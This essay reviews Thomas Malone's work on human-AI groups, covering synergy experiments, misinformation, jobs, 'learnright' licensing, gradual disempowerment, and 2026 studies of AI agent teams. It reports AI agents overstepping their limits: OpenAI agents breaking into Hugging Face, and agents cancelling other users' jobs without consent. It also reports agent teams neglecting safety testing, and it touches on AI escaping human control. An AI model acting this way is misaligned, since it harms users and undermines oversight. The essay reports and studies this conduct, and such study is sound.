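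The successes he mentioned in that interview differed from most of the experiments. Google Search depends on people to write the web pages, software to index them and other people to use the results. In the experiments, the person and the AI usually both tried to answer the same question, and then the person chose between the answers. Combinations may work when, as at Boeing, each member does a part of the job that the others can't do as well. That would also fit the better results on creative tasks, where a person can outline a report and leave the drafting to a machine.

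A large field experiment from 2025 had more favorable results for AI assistance but didn't test for synergy. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. So AI was at least as useful as a human colleague, and a colleague added very little once someone had AI. The experiment didn't include AI working alone, so it doesn't show whether the professionals improved on what AI would have produced without them.

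Kong, Huttenlocher and colleagues at MIT have since worked out one reason why combinations fail, as Zewe (2026) describes in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. The researchers built a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI. In their model, the team can do badly when the person doesn't realize that the AI is telling them something they already know.

Suppose a radiologist is 70% sure of a diagnosis, and an AI that is right 70% of the time agrees. If the AI's evidence is independent, the radiologist should now be about 84% sure (0.49 / 0.58). But if the AI relied on exactly the same features of the scan as the radiologist, the radiologist should stay at 70%. A radiologist who moves to 84% anyway may skip a second test that would have caught a mistake. Better AI doesn't remove this problem, because a very accurate assistant can still repeat what its user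 already knows. Kong and colleagues suggest showing users how uncertain the AI is, or training the AI to fill gaps in users' knowledge.

Synergy may also become harder to achieve as AI improves. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were the stronger partner, but that is true of fewer and fewer tasks. When the machine is stronger, a group can avoid doing worse than the machine by simply using its answer, but then it does no better either. For groups to act more intelligently than any computer, as Malone predicts, their human members will have to contribute knowledge the machine lacks, and the group will have to recognize when that knowledge should change the answer.

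## The risks Malone sees and how people might keep control

Malone is optimistic about computers in the long run, but in 2024 he told Asian Management Insights that nothing guarantees they will make things better and that they can also make a group less intelligent. The dangers he described there come mostly from groups people already belong to, such as electorates, markets and countries at war.

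### False news, feeds and killer robots

One of his examples is false news that influences voters. Anyone who misleads enough voters can change an election result without tampering with the vote. In *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Cai, YeckehZaare, Malone and colleagues point out that social media already helped misinformation spread, and that AI now also increases the amount created.

In a 2019 interview with Guszcza and Schwartz, Malone said society could leave false news to markets (which he thought hadn't worked very well so far), have governments regulate it, or let respected organizations rate the credibility of online news sources. He didn't choose among these options. Ratings would help only readers who trust the raters, and people who believe false news may well distrust them.

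Malone blames addictive social media feeds on the advertising that funds them. A company that hosts an online community often chooses which posts people see with an algorithm designed to maximize advertising revenue. He told MIT CSAIL Alliances that the companies' "real customers are not the users" but the advertisers, and that companies supported by subscriptions would have more reason to do what users want. He is probably right, but subscriptions don't remove the problem entirely, because a company that charges by the month also benefits when people find its service hard to give up.

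Chatbots could develop the same problem. Cai and colleagues ask whether chatbots should have to disclose the sponsors who affect which products they emphasize. They also ask whether something like a therapist's code of conduct should apply to an AI that advises people on personal problems. Another risk they mention is that an AI can give someone correct information that helps them make an atomic or biological weapon.

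The other risks Malone sees concern power struggles in ecosystems, where the strongest get their way. These include wars between countries and conflicts among corporations, governments, voters and communities within one country. Malone says computers can change the balance of power in these struggles, and he gives killer robots as an example of a bad change. He doesn't explain how the robots would change the balance, but a government with enough of them might be able to fight a war or put down a revolt without persuading many people to serve.

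Neither the 2024 interview nor the 2026 study mentions the danger that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is best known for, a machine that pursues its own goals and escapes human control. Cai and colleagues call their list "only a tiny subset" of the issues, so we shouldn't conclude that Malone dismisses this one. Still, it is a big omission in 2026, because AI agents have already done serious damage that nobody asked them to do. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many agents took part, which made them a supermind by Malone's definition, so his framework ought to cover the incident.

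### Jobs

Malone thinks people worry too much about losing their jobs to computers. "We should probably relax about this," he told Baskin in 2018. Past automation hadn't caused massive long-term unemployment, and he expected new jobs to outnumber the lost ones. But he wanted displaced workers to get help during the transition, such as retraining, better matching to jobs and, if necessary, money for those who could no longer support themselves.

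Malone told MIT CSAIL Alliances that his grandfather, who moved to a farm in New Mexico in the 1930s, would not have known what a website designer or a social media influencer was. By Malone's figures, more than 90% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1800 and less than 2% do today. People can easily imagine losing today's jobs, but the jobs that will replace them would sound as strange to us as our jobs would have sounded to his grandfather.

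This may explain why people overestimate job losses. But farmers' grandchildren could become website designers partly because no machine could do that work. If AI can learn a new job as soon as it appears, employers have much less reason to hire a person for it. In 2019 Malone expected people to keep their advantage over machines for the foreseeable future in general intelligence, interpersonal skills and physical work in unpredictable places, such as plumbing under an old sink. Machines have since become much more general, so his argument now depends more on the interpersonal and physical skills.

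Malone also considered what would happen if machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people. He said we would still want people for some things, such as keeping us company or playing football, because machines playing football wouldn't be as entertaining. That seems right, but sport won't employ many people, because a few football players can entertain millions of viewers. Companionship could employ far more, if the people who want it can pay for it.

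His more recent comments are mainly about the speed of change. MIT Sloan quotes him telling the Guardian that "many people are overestimating the rate at which jobs will change", as they did with the dotcom boom and self-driving cars. He added that blaming AI for job cuts gives a struggling company a better story. But he also signed "We Must Act Now", which warns of large-scale job displacement. The two positions are compatible, since a slow change can still put many people out of work.

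Malone's study with Cai gives some idea of which work AI affects most. The team started with about 20,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's occupational database, broke them into simpler activities and arranged these in family trees, so that "write report" comes under "write". They then classified 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots by the activity each one performs or helps with. Activities involving information accounted for 72% of the estimated market value and physical activities for 12%. The top 1.6% of activities accounted for over 60% of the value.

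The Boston Globe covered this way of analyzing work. According to MIT News, the newspaper reported that AI mainly threatens workers who manage information, though Malone thinks health care jobs are relatively safe because they require empathy, ethics and teamwork. The article's headline gave an estimate that more than 200,000 Boston-area workers could lose their jobs to AI. That figure isn't Malone's and matches a Tufts University report described by Digital Planet.

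Cai and colleagues didn't separate applications that replace a worker from those that help one, so we can't estimate from their data how many jobs will disappear. They also inferred what AI can do from the products on sale, which will miss anything possible that nobody sells yet.

### A right to license learning

In 2023, Malone first proposed "learnright", a new law for people whose writing, art or music helps train AI, as Eastwood explains in *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training*. Copyright law stops people from copying a work without permission but lets them learn from it. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*, argue that this made sense only because humans learn slowly. Unlike a person, an AI system can memorize thousands of artists' works and instantly produce variations that compete with the originals.

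Learnright would add a seventh exclusive right to copyright law, so that AI companies would need a license before training on protected work. Creators would have to register their work to be protected. They could then negotiate through agents, specialized brokers or a clearinghouse like ASCAP, which collects royalties from radio stations and venues for songwriters and publishers. Supply and demand would set the price. To enforce the law, Malone and Pasquale propose mandatory audits of training data, rewards for whistleblowers and penalties well above the cost of a license.

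Other scholars have proposed levies or compulsory licenses, but Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, prefer an exclusive right. An exclusive right lets creators refuse to have their work used, whereas a compulsory license lets a company use the work as long as it pays.

Their main argument is that if AI can cheaply imitate new work, people will have less reason to create it, and AI companies will eventually run short of original material. They are also troubled that AI companies use other people's work without paying but complain when someone takes theirs, as American companies did when they accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of stealing from them.

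Some legal scholars think collective licensing would be too cumbersome. Malone and Pasquale reply that workable payment schemes have emerged for many earlier technologies. The size of the payments seems a more serious problem. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year for ten million registered works, the average work would earn $100 a year. That would hardly keep a novelist writing if AI had destroyed the market for novels. Learnright could still give creators a fairer share of the profits, but that argument is separate from the one about incentives.

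### Wanting control and keeping it

Malone approaches the question of control much as he does learnright, with which he is trying to solve a problem with AI by changing the rules of a market. He thinks people will probably still want to set computers' goals and judge the results by human values. He also thinks that the kind of group people choose, and how they design it, will affect what it does. In 2019 he said that humanity's fate depends on the choices of one "giant global supermind" to which everyone belongs. He wants people to work out which values they think are wisest and then shape their groups to achieve them.

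A little evidence supports Malone's prediction about what people will want. Cai and colleagues found no AI applications in their data for authorizing, assigning or giving orders, and they suggest that human preferences and worries about accountability may be part of the reason. But this evidence is weak, because Malone had said software for assigning tasks to workers was likely to become more common.

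People may fail to stay in charge even if they want to. Malone admits that he checks the newspapers on his phone several times a day when he shouldn't, and says it is hard to stop because very wealthy companies have incentives to capture people's attention. He keeps doing it even though he understands how this works and would like to behave differently.

People also need to be able to judge a machine's results. In the 2024 meta-analysis Malone co-wrote, adding a person to a stronger AI usually made the results worse, which gives employers a reason to leave the person out. Malone could reply that judging by values is different from judging accuracy. A patient may know much less medicine than an AI and still be the right person to decide whether a painful treatment is worth an extra year of life. But the patient needs to know what the treatment is likely to do. If only the AI can predict this,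 an error or bias in its prediction could determine the patient's choice.

### If institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any machine seizing it. States and firms serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need employees. If AI did the work, governments could tax AI companies and firms could manage without staff, so threatening to strike or refusing to serve would achieve little. People might keep the right to vote, but politicians would risk less by ignoring them or changing the election rules.

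Malone's idea of an ecosystem strengthens this objection. If machines make better and faster decisions, a firm that insists on human decisions will tend to lose business to one that doesn't. The managers of both firms might prefer to keep people in charge but feel they have to give up control.

His framework also suggests a reply, though this is a reconstruction and Malone might not accept it. Institutions have reasons to serve people besides needing their labor. A retired person's vote counts as much as a worker's, and many democracies provide pensions and medical care to people who will never work again. Voters still have bargaining power and could use it now to create more protections, perhaps by spreading ownership of AI companies or requiring elected bodies to approve certain decisions. Cheaper voting by computer could also give people a direct say on many more questions.

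I think this reply shows that people could lose their economic value without losing control, but not that the protections would last. The bargaining power of workers, who expect to retire one day themselves, helps protect retired people's pensions. We have little idea how a democracy would treat its citizens if almost nobody's work mattered. A country that slows down its decisions to keep people involved may also lose out to one that doesn't. Countries would have to agree on limits and enforce them, which is hard in what Malone calls an ecosystem.

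### Groups of AI agents

Malone told MIT CSAIL Alliances that inventing new kinds of organizations is at least as important as inventing the technologies that make them possible. Two studies from late 2026 tested how much organization matters in groups made up only of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. One task was to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly condition. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant catching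 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the software treated nobody else.

A more capable model didn't reliably make a safer team. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

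Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished software, and less likely to fix a problem they found, because it lay outside their part of the job. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

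Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

The single agent is a flawed standard, because software that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score but be very expensive. The teams' lower scores partly reflect a different tradeoff between safety and cost. But nobody instructed the teams to give safety less weight, so dividing up the work evidently changed what they did.

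In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents, each working for a different user, with a single agent serving everyone. They used 77 scenarios across four settings, in which the users competed for something limited. In scenarios where researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%.

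Agents were less likely to act in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without their consent, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. This is uncomfortably close to Malone's description of an ecosystem.

Better organization helped here too, but the right change depended on the setting. At a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. For shared food orders and travel bookings, putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better. When the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed to honor a user's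 request, the block fixed 73% of them, compared with 45% when the cases were rerun unchanged.

In both studies, the same models did much better or worse depending on how the researchers organized them, which supports Malone's view that organization matters as much as technology. The studies give less support to his hope that groups will be smarter than individuals, because most of the teams did worse than one agent until someone redesigned them.

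The results also suggest that people could keep the role Malone expects them to want if a person were responsible for safety and had the authority to change anything the agents build. Neither study tested this, and the person would have to understand the whole system well enough to notice what eight fast programmers had missed. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that a shared workspace may have no one in charge. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but nobody can appoint one for competing companies or for two countries at war.
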